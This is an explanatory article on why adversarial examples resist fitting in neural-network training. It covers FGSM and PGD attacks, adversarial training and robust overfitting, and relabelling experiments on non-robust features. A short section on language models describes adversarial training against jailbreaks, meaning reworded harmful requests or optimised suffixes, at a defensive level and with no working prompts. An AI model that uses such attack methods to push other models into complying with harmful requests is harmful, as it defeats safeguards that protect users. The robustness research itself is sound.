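# Why adversarial examples are harder to fit than clean examples during neural network training

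## What it means for a network to fit an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, to increase a machine-learning model's error on it. Most of the research concerns images. In an early demonstration, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shifted every pixel value in a photograph by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. This changed the label that GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, gave the photograph.

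When a neural network trains on ordinary images, its error on them falls close to zero, but its error on adversarial examples, which are slightly perturbed copies of those images, stays high. If it trains on the adversarial examples instead, its error on them falls slowly and often levels off. Explaining why they are harder to fit requires more precise terms than "error" and "hard".

### Loss, gradients and attacks

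A classifier is a function that takes an input $x$, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns a probability for each of several classes. In a neural network, this function depends on many adjustable numbers called weights, written $\theta$. During training, the loss $L$ measures how far the output is from the correct label $y$. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. Fitting an example means bringing its loss close to zero, which requires the network to give the correct class a probability close to 1.

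Training fits the network to examples by gradient descent. The gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ gives, for every weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. The training program moves all the weights a small step in the opposite direction, then repeats this on the next batch of examples. The learning rate sets the size of the step.

An attacker also uses the gradient of the loss, but holds the weights fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$, and changes the pixels to increase the loss. This requires full knowledge of the network, which the US standards institute NIST (2025) calls white-box access. NIST defines an adversarial example by whether it changes the model's prediction. Loss is a better measure of fit, because a network can label a perturbed image correctly but with low confidence.

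The perturbation budget, $\varepsilon$, is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. An $\ell_\infty$ budget caps the change to each pixel value separately, while an $\ell_2$ budget caps the Euclidean length of the whole change. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) takes the customary budgets from the public leaderboard RobustBench. The $\ell_\infty$ budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are collections of small photographs in ten and a hundred classes, and 4/255 on the larger ImageNet collection. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every colour value in the image by up to 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. CIFAR-10 also has an alternative $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5.

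Two attacks recur throughout the literature. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)).$$

Every pixel value moves by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. If the loss were a linear function of the input, no perturbation within the budget could do more damage. The loss of a deep network bends, though, and a single long step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes several small steps of size $\alpha$:

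$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

The projection $\Pi$ moves any value outside the budget back to the budget's edge. The attack usually starts from a random point within the budget. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8 for its CIFAR-10 networks, on a pixel scale from 0 to 255.

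### Clean loss, adversarial loss, robust accuracy

Clean loss is the average loss on unperturbed inputs. Adversarial loss is the highest loss within the perturbation budget around each input, averaged over the data. Nobody can compute that maximum for a large network, so researchers use the highest loss an attack finds. Every measured adversarial loss is therefore a lower bound, and a weak attack makes a network look better fitted than it is. A weak attack also inflates robust accuracy, the share of inputs still classified correctly under attack. One CIFAR-10 network trained by Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty steps.

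The gap between attacks can be much wider than that. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that a network trained on FGSM examples reached 98.1% accuracy under FGSM but only 13.0% under ten steps of PGD. NIST warns that the field has a history of publishing defences that looked good against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones. A robust accuracy figure therefore means very little without the attack and budget used to measure it.

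Fitting concerns the training images, so low robust accuracy on test images is, by itself, weak evidence that a network failed to fit its adversarial training examples. It may have fitted them and generalised badly. In Bunzel's comparison, the most robust CIFAR-10 model has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy at 8/255 under a standard ensemble of four attacks, while the best ordinary model reaches 99.5% on clean images. All of these results are on test images. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work in which large enough networks brought their adversarial error on the training set to almost 0%.

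### Training against an attack

Standard training minimises the clean loss. Adversarial training minimises the adversarial loss, which puts one optimisation inside another. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, state the objective in the form now usual, for $n$ training examples and a network $f_\theta$:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x_i + \delta), y_i).$$

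The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. At each step, the program runs PGD on a batch of images against the current weights, then takes an ordinary gradient-descent step on the perturbed images, treating them as fixed data. It discards those perturbations and computes new ones the next time it uses the same images.

Training on the perturbed example might not lower the adversarial loss, because each weight update also changes which perturbation is worst. Mądry and colleagues appeal to Danskin's theorem, under which the gradient at the worst perturbation gives a descent direction for the inner maximum if the loss is continuously differentiable. The theorem does not strictly apply, because common network components break the smoothness condition and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues support the method with their experiments, in which the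 adversarial loss on the training data fell.

A popular variant, TRADES, keeps the clean loss and adds a penalty. Its inventors, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from the robust error, the share of inputs that the attacker can get misclassified within the budget. They split it into the inputs that the network already gets wrong without any attack and the inputs that it gets right but that lie within $\varepsilon$ of the decision boundary, the surface where the classifier changes its answer. TRADES has one term for each part. In the version that *SORA* (2026) gives, the objective is

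$$\min_\theta \mathbb{E}\Big[ L(f_\theta(x), y) + \frac{1}{\lambda} \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big) \Big].$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the perturbed prediction has moved from the clean one, and it is zero when the two agree. The label does not appear in the penalty. A network that returned the same probabilities for every image would incur no penalty whatever, and only the clean loss would rule it out. (The attack needs a small random nudge to get going, since the divergence is at its minimum on the unperturbed image and has no gradient there.)

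The factor $1/\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two terms. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 for a mid-sized CIFAR-10 network, robust accuracy on test images rose from 26.5% to 50.6% and clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. *SORA* uses a factor of 6, as Zhang and colleagues recommend. A TRADES run minimises a different quantity from the adversarial loss, so training curves for the two should not share an axis.

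### Three claims and two plateaus

The statement that adversarial examples resist being fitted can express any of three claims:

- Standard training does not lower the loss on freshly made adversarial examples.
- Adversarial training lowers the adversarial loss slowly, or stalls.
- A network cannot fit a fixed set of adversarial images.

Networks easily fit a fixed set of adversarial examples. Once the attack has finished and the images are saved, they are labelled images like any others, so the claim that they are harder to fit than clean examples is false.

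The claim about standard training depends on the adversarial examples being freshly made. The attacker uses the network's current weights, so whenever training improves the network on clean images, the perturbed images change too. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* gives typical results in which a network, after standard training, correctly classifies 99.3% of clean test inputs, 14.3% under FGSM and 1.46% under ten steps of PGD.

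Adversarial training may fit examples slowly or stall, depending on the network, the budget and the example. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD stalled and gave every image the same label, although standard training could make the same networks accurate. Liu and colleagues describe much slower convergence than on clean data, but large networks still converge almost fully. Some training images are also harder to fit than others within a single run. Lee and colleagues selected the 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images that networks misclassified most often during training. Under adversarial training, robust accuracy on these images began to rise when the learning rate dropped at epoch 100 (an epoch is one pass through the data), just as robust accuracy on test images began to fall. An average adversarial loss therefore mixes images that the network fitted early with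 images that it fitted late and, in Lee and colleagues' view, only by memorising their labels.

The word "plateau" also causes confusion because the literature uses it for two different things. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD twenty times from random starting points around a single image, with the weights frozen. The loss climbed, then levelled off after a few steps, and the runs ended at similar losses. Even with 100,000 restarts per image, they found no outliers far above the rest. This plateau suggests that PGD reaches about as high a loss as a gradient-based attack will reach at those weights, which is a good reason to trust it as a measurement. It doesn't show whether training can lower that loss.

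The other plateau appears over the course of training, as the weights change and the adversarial loss falls and then flattens. Each point on this curve is an average, over many examples, of the loss at which the attack levelled off. Only the plateau over training is relevant to whether networks can fit adversarial examples. Clean and adversarial error can level off at different times. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a larger network on a mixture of clean and FGSM examples of handwritten digits, the clean error on held-out digits levelled off while the adversarial error was still changing, so they used the adversarial error to decide when to stop training.

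### A linear example with eleven coordinates

For a linear classifier with two classes, the losses on a clean example and on its adversarial version both have exact formulas, so they can be compared directly. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let the classifier predict the sign of the weighted sum $w \cdot x$. The margin $y(w \cdot x)$ is positive when the prediction is correct, and the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, is $\log(1 + e^{-\text{margin}})$.

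Suppose that the attacker may change each coordinate by at most $\varepsilon$. The most harmful change to coordinate $j$ pushes it the full distance against the label, which costs the classifier $\varepsilon|w_j|$ of margin. The costs add up over the coordinates, so the worst-case margin is

$$y(w \cdot x) - \varepsilon \|w\|_1,$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. Goodfellow and colleagues derived the training loss that follows from this, and noted that FGSM is exact here: its single step lands on the worst perturbation. Liu and colleagues give the version for other norms. Under an $\ell_2$ budget, for instance, the attacker removes $\varepsilon$ times the Euclidean length of $w$.

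Suppose an input has label $+1$, one coordinate of value 1 and ten of value 0.1, and that $\varepsilon = 0.2$. The table compares weights spread over all eleven coordinates with a weight on the strong coordinate alone, at two scales.

| Weights | Clean margin | Clean loss | Worst-case margin | Adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven at 1 | 2 | 0.127 | −0.2 | 0.798 |
| Strong at 1, weak at 0 | 1 | 0.313 | 0.8 | 0.371 |
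| All eleven at 5 | 10 | 0.00005 | −1 | 1.313 |
| Strong at 5, weak at 0 | 5 | 0.007 | 4 | 0.018 |

With all weights at 1, the ten weak coordinates together contribute as much clean margin as the strong one, and the clean loss is low. Under attack, each weak coordinate goes from 0.1 to −0.1 and counts against the correct label. The adversarial loss is then 0.798, higher than the 0.693 a classifier gets by assigning each label a probability of 0.5. Setting the ten weak weights to zero more than doubles the clean loss, to 0.313, but cuts the adversarial loss by more than half. The weak coordinates are a small example of non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label on clean data but that an attacker can reverse within the budget.

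If the model uses all eleven coordinates, multiplying the weights by five brings the clean loss close to zero but raises the adversarial loss, because it makes a negative margin more negative. If the model uses the strong coordinate alone, the same scaling moves both losses towards zero, so the model can fit this adversarial example. When the attacker's budget $\varepsilon$ is 1 or more, the attacker can cancel the strong coordinate too, and the best weights are all zero. Liu and colleagues prove a similar result for linear classifiers with three or more classes, where a large enough budget makes a constant answer optimal.

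The table compares weight settings but does not predict which one training would reach. Gradient descent on the clean loss of this one input, starting from zero, would produce weights in the ratio 1 to 0.1, which have a positive worst-case margin. Clean training may not give a robust classifier when the strong coordinate is sometimes wrong. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) analyses a distribution in which one coordinate matches the label with probability $p$, say 95%, and $d$ further coordinates are noisy, each with a small average $\eta$ in the label's direction. Pooling enough weak coordinates gives better than 99% clean accuracy, which the strong coordinate cannot match, so minimising the clean loss leads the classifier to rely on the weak ones.

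For a linear classifier with a closely related loss, they prove that minimising the clean loss gives more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy when $\varepsilon$ is at least $2\eta$. The eleven-coordinate example has $\varepsilon = 2\eta$, but it has only ten weak coordinates, and the proof needs at least 1,600 when $\eta = 0.1$. Minimising the adversarial loss instead makes clean and robust accuracy both equal to $p$. If $p$ = 95%, the classifier still gets one input in twenty wrong, with or without an attack, and the adversarial loss over the distribution levels off above zero however long training runs.

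## How clean and adversarial loss change over training

Researchers usually plot a network's accuracy or error (the share of inputs it gets wrong) during training, and plot its loss less often. But adversarial loss can keep rising while robust accuracy stays flat. In the eleven-coordinate example, multiplying every weight by five raised the adversarial loss without changing the prediction.

### Standard training and delayed robustness

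In standard training, clean accuracy rises quickly and then levels off near its maximum. Robust accuracy under PGD usually stays close to zero throughout at common perturbation budgets. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* gives a typical robust accuracy of under 2% at the end of training.

Some networks become robust if standard training continues long enough. In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) trained networks only on clean data and continued long after the networks had fitted it. After each weight update, they ran PGD on test images and recorded the accuracy. A ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, began to resist the attack on CIFAR-10 after about 10,000 updates. By 200,000 updates, its robust accuracy almost equalled its clean test accuracy. Humayun and colleagues call this delayed robustness. Grokking, the term their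 title refers to, is when a network starts to generalise to test data long after it has fitted its training data.

They saw the same late rise in several other networks. One was a fully connected network with four layers of 200 units, trained on 1,000 handwritten MNIST digits. Others were small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a ResNet18 trained on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They also trained a 12-layer GPT, a small version of the transformer design behind most language models, to predict the next character of Shakespeare.

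The attacks used budgets from 0.03 to 0.20, with ten PGD steps, or 100 on MNIST. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.03 is just under the customary 8/255. At face value, the results show that a long run of standard training can produce robustness at a budget where it normally produces almost none. However, PGD relies on the gradient, and a network trained far past zero error can have a loss so flat around each image that the gradient is useless to the attack. This is a form of gradient masking, which can make a network appear robust when a stronger attack would succeed. Humayun and colleagues tried AutoAttack, the ensemble of four attacks that RobustBench uses, in a run where clean generalisation also arrived late, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose there too.

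To track changes inside the networks, they measured local complexity. Most of their networks use ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input through unchanged. Such a network is piecewise linear, with boundaries between the linear pieces wherever a unit's input crosses zero. Local complexity estimates how many of these boundaries pass close to a data point $x$. They pick $P$ (usually 25) random perpendicular unit vectors $v_1, \dots, v_P$ and a small radius $r$ (usually 0.005), and feed the points $x \pm r v_p$ through the network. The local complexity at $x$ is the number of units, summed over all layers, whose input is positive for some of these points and negative for others.

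In most runs this number fell at first, rose until the network had fitted its training data, and then fell again. The second fall always began before robust accuracy started to rise. Humayun and colleagues say they don't know why the seams first gather around the data and later move away. In *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, Patel and Montúfar (2025) replicated the late drop in similar experiments. They also proved that, under their own definition of local complexity, a low value limits how much the network's output can vary over the data.

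Delayed robustness is less general than the word "always" in the title of Humayun and colleagues' paper suggests. The networks that showed it had no batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's input using the mean and spread of the current batch and is common in convolutional image classifiers. When Humayun and colleagues added it to their CIFAR-10 networks, robustness rose much later or did not show the delayed rise at all. Larger batches, wider or deeper networks and more training data all made the rise happen earlier, while more training data with random labels delayed it.

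### The same effect at much smaller budgets

*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, November 2026) tracked delayed robustness with AutoAttack instead of PGD alone, to rule out gradient masking. The paper studied massive activations, a handful of values inside a network that grow several orders of magnitude larger than the rest, and tracked the three largest alongside local complexity and robust accuracy. The largest activations grew while local complexity fell and robust accuracy rose in a fully connected network (MLP) on MNIST, a small GPT on Shakespeare, and Pythia 160M, a language model with 160 million parameters and public checkpoints (copies of its weights saved at different points in training). A ResNet18 and two vision transformers behaved the same way.

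In the experiments on small datasets, robustness rose long after clean accuracy had levelled off. In the Pythia models, it rose relatively earlier in training. Fahradyan and colleagues suggest that this is because Pythia's training set is much larger, which fits the earlier finding that robustness rises sooner with more data.

The budgets in these experiments are very small. For the ResNet18 and the vision transformers, $\varepsilon$ was 0.0025, which is about a twelfth of 8/255 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. For the MNIST network it was 0.03, a tenth of what Mądry and colleagues used on MNIST. For the language models, it was 0.01 for the small GPT and 0.001 for Pythia 160M. These two can't be compared with pixel budgets, because the attack changed the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent pieces of text inside the model. An attacker who can only type text could not make most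 of these changes.

Even so, Pythia 160M was far from robust. Fahradyan and colleagues found that only 6.64% of its next-token predictions stayed the same under attack. Setting the six largest activations to zero cut this to 0.98%, while zeroing six random activations left it at 6.05%. The researchers take this as evidence that massive activations help cause the model's robustness. But zeroing the six largest also cut clean accuracy from 41.2% to 21.1%, so part of the fall in robustness may come from general damage to the model.

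### Adversarial training and robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) gave the first full account of how error changes during adversarial training, in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. For their main experiment, they repeated the CIFAR-10 training of Mądry and colleagues on a Wide ResNet, a convolutional network with 28 layers and ten times the standard width. The attack was ten steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255. They trained for 200 epochs and cut the learning rate by a factor of ten at epochs 100 and 150.

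When the learning rate dropped after the first hundred epochs, robust error on the test images fell sharply to 43.2%, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training. Robust error on the training images continued to fall over the same period. Rice and colleagues named this robust overfitting. Clean test error improved slightly, from 13.9% at the best checkpoint to 13.4% at the end, so someone monitoring only clean accuracy would have had no reason to stop training early.

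Rice and colleagues found the same pattern on every dataset they tried. In the table, "best" is the checkpoint with the lowest robust test error.

| Dataset | Budget | Robust test error, best | Robust test error, end | Clean test error, best | Clean test error, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.9% | 13.4% |
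| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 47.3% | 45.9% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 37.0% | 50.5% |

The ImageNet row needs some caution because Rice and colleagues continued training an existing robust network, and its robust error fluctuated by about nine points over the last epochs. ImageNet is also the only row where clean error got worse. With an $\ell_2$ budget, robust test error also rose on all four datasets, by 1.2 points on SVHN to 31.8 points on ImageNet.

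When robust overfitting begins depends on the learning rate. On SVHN, where training started at a rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1, it began before the first drop in the rate, and after only nine epochs under the $\ell_2$ attack. Rice and colleagues also tried schedules that lower the rate gradually. These gave smoother curves, but the test error still started rising at some point, and its minimum was always higher than with the sudden drop.

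Robust overfitting also depends on the perturbation budget. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) plots robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 training and test images for budgets of 2, 4, 6 and 8/255. The overfitting is fairly mild at 2/255 and more severe at the larger budgets.

Rice and colleagues plot the training error without stating its final value, but they report that a network half the width of their main one was still well short of fitting all its adversarial training examples. Larger networks can come much closer, judging by earlier work that Liu and colleagues cite. In Rice and colleagues' own runs, wider networks also had lower test error. Doubling the width of the main network lowered robust test error to 41.8% at its best point in training and 48.8% at the end, but the error still rose between the two.

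The same pattern appears with methods other than PGD training. With TRADES, robust test error on CIFAR-10 rose from a low of 45.0% to 50.6% at the end of training. With FGSM, it rose from 53.7% to 59.8%, even after Rice and colleagues had shortened the attack's step to avoid catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained against a one-step attack suddenly loses its robustness to stronger ones. Running PGD on the training images reveals catastrophic overfitting but not robust overfitting. During robust overfitting, the network keeps getting better at resisting the attack on those images.

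The simplest remedy is to stop early. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images, tracked robust error on them, and kept the checkpoint with the lowest error. For a smaller network, an 18-layer ResNet, that checkpoint had 46.9% robust test error, compared with 46.7% for the best checkpoint of the whole run. Early stopping also made plain PGD training perform as well as TRADES, whose published result had also relied on an early checkpoint.

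Penalties on large weights worked less well. Weak penalties did not remove the overfitting. Strong penalties removed it by keeping the error on the adversarial training examples as high as the error on new adversarial examples.

Rice and colleagues got better results by adding 500,000 images that a standard classifier had labelled. Robust test error fell to 40.2% at best, without severe overfitting, although it still varied by almost ten percentage points after the training error had levelled off. Researchers have since proposed several causes of robust overfitting, including noisy labels and memorising hard examples.

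### Robust accuracy in 2026

Much of the later progress has come from more data, particularly images generated by diffusion models. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) can be compared fairly directly with Rice and colleagues' work, because it uses a Wide ResNet of the same depth and width as their main network. Rice and colleagues' best checkpoint had a robust accuracy of 56.8% under ten steps of PGD. Training with generated images gives 67.31% under AutoAttack, a stronger test. Using a diffusion model's internal representations as an additional training signal raises this to 67.86%.

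Larger networks do better still. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey from October, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is about 74%. The network that reached it trained on 300 million generated images, compared with 50,000 in the original training set, and used more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. The researchers who trained it also fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts accuracy from the amount of computation. It predicts a plateau near 90%, which would take about $10^{30}$ operations to reach, roughly a billion times as many. Extrapolating that far is rough at best, but it suggests that scaling up networks, data and computation will not close the gap soon.

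The slightly higher figure of 75.28% in Bunzel's comparison comes from a network with MeanSparse, a modification applied after training. MeanSparse also leads on ImageNet (62.12% robust accuracy at 4/255 and 78.8% clean accuracy) and on CIFAR-100 (44.78% robust accuracy at 8/255). The newest model on the RobustBench leaderboard dates from 2024, so the list may not reflect current practice.

All of these are test figures, so they are weak evidence of how well the networks fitted their training examples.

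### Language models

Language models have no equally well-established set of adversarial-training curves. The results for the small GPT and Pythia come from standard training, with attacks used only for measurement. Adversarial training of a language model usually aims instead to stop the model from complying with harmful requests that an attacker has reworded or extended with an optimised string of text. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) describes this as less straightforward than training an image classifier because the space of possible inputs is vast and varied, and because the model produces its answer one token at a time, so each token depends on the ones before it.

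A larger input space also makes a training curve harder to interpret. An image attack searches a small, fixed neighbourhood around each picture. Distributional Adversarial Training, a recent method for language models, samples new harmful prompts during training and then searches for damaging changes to each one. If the adversarial loss stays high, the model may be failing to learn, or the sampled prompts may be getting harder.

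*Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) analyses training theoretically in a model much simpler than a real language model. It has a single linear layer of attention, the operation transformers use to combine information from different tokens. The exact adversarial loss is hard to analyse because each step contains its own maximisation, so the paper uses an upper bound on the loss instead. Training that lowers this bound also pushes down the adversarial loss, and if the initial weights are small enough, the analysis gives the solution that training converges to. Real language models have many nonlinear layers, and the result does not predict how fast their adversarial loss would fall.

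### Which claims the curves support

The curves show that accuracy on freshly made adversarial examples stays low during standard training at the usual perturbation budgets. This supports, but does not directly show, the claim that standard training does not lower the loss on those examples, at least for image classifiers with batch normalisation. Delayed robustness is a real exception, but in the runs that used AutoAttack throughout, it appeared at budgets far below the usual ones.

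The evidence only partly supports the claim that adversarial training lowers the adversarial loss slowly or stalls. Training does stall at a high training error when networks are too small or their weights are strongly penalized. But in the main CIFAR-10 run of Rice and colleagues, robust error on the training images was still falling late in training, even though the error on test images had started to rise.

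These curves can't show whether a network can fit a fixed set of adversarial images, because every run kept generating new ones against the current weights.

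## Adversarial examples that networks fit easily

A researcher can test whether a network can fit a fixed set of adversarial images by generating the images once, saving them, and training a new network on them in the ordinary way. Several groups have done this, mostly to learn what adversarial perturbations contain, and their networks learned easily from the saved images.

### Training on the attacker's labels

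The best-known experiment comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They started with a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10 in the standard way. For each training image, they picked a target class and ran 100 steps of PGD, with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, to make the network assign the image to that class. (This attack lowers the loss on the target label, whereas the attacks described so far raise the loss on the correct one.) They then labeled each perturbed image with its target class. For example, a photograph of a dog that the network now classified as a cat was labeled "cat", though it might look unchanged to a person. They trained a new network on these images and labels, and tested it on clean photographs with the correct labels.

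The training set had two versions. In the first, the target class was random, so the visible content of an image had almost nothing to do with its label. In the second, the target was the class after the image's original class in the CIFAR-10 list, so every dog was labeled "frog" and every frog "horse". A network that learned from the visible content of the second version would call dogs frogs and get almost every clean test image wrong.

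*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, January 2026) repeated both experiments. The table gives accuracy on clean test images, where guessing would score 10%.

| Training set | Original experiment | 2026 replication |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images, correct labels | 95.3% | 94.1% |
| Perturbed images, random target as label | 63.3% | 62.0% |
| Perturbed images, next class as label | 43.7% | 33.4% |

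On a nine-class version of ImageNet, Ilyas and colleagues got 87.9% test accuracy after training on adversarial examples with random targets and 64.4% when the target depended on the original class, compared with 96.6% after training on clean images.

The perturbation was the only thing that tied each image to the correct meaning of its new label, so the new networks must have learned from the perturbations. What they learned also worked on unperturbed photographs. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that the perturbations contain non-robust features. For example, PGD adds a faint pattern that the first network associates with cats. The second network learns to label images with that pattern "cat", which works on real photographs of cats because they contain the pattern too.

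Perhaps the attack also made the dog look slightly more like a cat in ways a person could recognise. Gabriel Goh later found that this leakage could account for a small part of the accuracy with random targets. It can't explain the result with shifted labels, where the visible content points to the wrong answer. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues also made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network, which relies much less on non-robust features. Accuracy on clean images fell to 25.2% with random targets and 5.8% with shifted labels. In the shifted case, the new network labelled 65.5% of clean test images as the next class in the list, so it had learned from the visible content.

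The effect extends beyond everyday photographs. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, repeated the random-target experiment on five sets of medical images with a budget of 4/255. All five networks did well above chance. One reached 59.24% on tissue slides, where guessing would score 11%, and another reached 81.62% on chest X-rays with two classes. (Both figures are averages over the classes, so that common classes do not dominate.)

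Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. For each training image, they altered an unrelated image until both produced nearly the same activations in the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network. They then gave the altered image the first image's label. A new network trained on only the altered images with standard training had 85.4% clean accuracy and 21.85% robust accuracy at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, compared with 0% robust accuracy after standard training on the original images. The training data therefore affect a network's robustness even when the training method stays the same.

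This gain nearly disappeared at a larger perturbation size when Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment with an $\ell_\infty$ attack. Robust accuracy was 42.2% at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where an adversarially trained network had 61.6%. They found that the new network had returned to using non-robust features.

The relabelling experiments measure accuracy on clean test images, so they do not show how fast the training loss fell. But a network would be unlikely to learn to recognise cats from perturbations it had failed to fit.

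### Adversarial images that teach nothing about clean ones

Not all adversarial perturbations contain useful patterns. PGD tends to add useful patterns because it follows the gradient towards the target class, and that gradient points towards features that predict the class. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) gives the example of an attack that makes a network classify a dog as an aeroplane and also makes the picture slightly bluer, because aeroplanes usually appear against the sky.

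Nakkiran designed an attack to avoid this. It uses the network under attack, $f$, and ten more networks, $f_1, \dots, f_{10}$, that differ only in their random starting weights. For an image with correct label $y$ and target $t$, the attack looks for a perturbed image $x'$ within the budget that minimises

$$L(f, x', t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x', y).$$

The first term pushes $f$'s prediction towards the target, and the second keeps the other ten networks' predictions correct. A pattern that all the networks associate with aeroplanes would raise the second term, so the attack has to exploit something specific to $f$.

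Nakkiran then repeated the shifted-label experiment on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The first two columns show how often each attack produced its target class, and the last two show how a network trained on the perturbed images classified clean test images.

| Attack | Success on the attacked network | Success on a freshly trained network | Correct class | Next class in the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
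| PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

Nakkiran's images fooled the network they were aimed at and almost no other. A network trained on them learned nothing useful about the correct labels but learned the wrong ones very well, and it classified most clean images of dogs as frogs. The task was easy because the network was in effect training on ordinary photographs with the class names shifted by one. Crawford and colleagues replicated this result, with 7.8% accuracy on the correct labels. With random targets, they got 11.3%, about what guessing would give.

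In their published response to Nakkiran, Ilyas and colleagues say their main claim is that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that they never claimed all do. Fixing only the other kind would therefore not make networks robust. They also welcome the finding that networks learn nothing from adversarial images that don't transfer between networks, since they had already argued that attacks transfer because different networks learn similar non-robust features.

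In Nakkiran's second example, the data contain no useful fragile patterns. Each image is all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can tell black from white even when an attacker may change each pixel by 0.9. But after a ResNet-18 had fitted 10,000 of these images to 99.9% accuracy, including the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel was enough to flip its answer on almost every test image. The network was robust after one epoch, before it had fitted the wrong labels.

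Crawford and colleagues estimated how common each kind of adversarial example is by training four more copies of the attacked network from different starting weights. They measured how much each perturbation changed the four copies' average prediction, on a scale where 1 is the typical difference between clean images of the two classes. They treated a score near zero as a sign that the attack exploited a quirk of the attacked network.

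On a standard CIFAR-10 network, 64.3% of the successful attacks scored below 0.1 at a budget of 1/255, but only 0.2% did at 8/255. With the larger budget, PGD almost always changes patterns that other networks also use. Against an adversarially trained network, 36.6% of the successful attacks scored below 0.1 at 8/255, which is the usual budget. So a good part of the changes that still fool a robust network at that budget seem to be specific to that network.

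These quirks are also easily disrupted. Crawford and colleagues applied the random crops, flips, small rotations and colour changes from training to two sets of adversarial images. Ordinary PGD images were still classified as their target class 95.1% of the time, compared with 3.9% for images made with Nakkiran's method, which returned to their original class 85.7% of the time.

### Perturbations that give away the label

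All the experiments so far trained networks on whole images. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks*, studied the perturbations alone. They subtracted each clean image from its adversarial version, labeled the difference with the image's correct class, and asked whether a linear classifier could separate these differences by label. They proved that it can do so perfectly for one-step attacks on certain networks.

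Their proof concerns a network with one hidden layer, $f(x) = a^\top \sigma(Wx)$, where $\sigma$ is the ReLU function and all the weights in $W$ and $a$ are random. There are two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$. The gradient of the output with respect to the input is

$$\nabla_x f(x) = W^\top D_x a,$$

where $D_x$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each hidden unit that is active on $x$ and a 0 for each unit that is not. The attack takes one step along the gradient of the loss, which is a positive number times $-y\,\nabla_x f(x)$. If the label is $+1$, the attack pushes the output down, and if it is $-1$, the attack pushes the output up.

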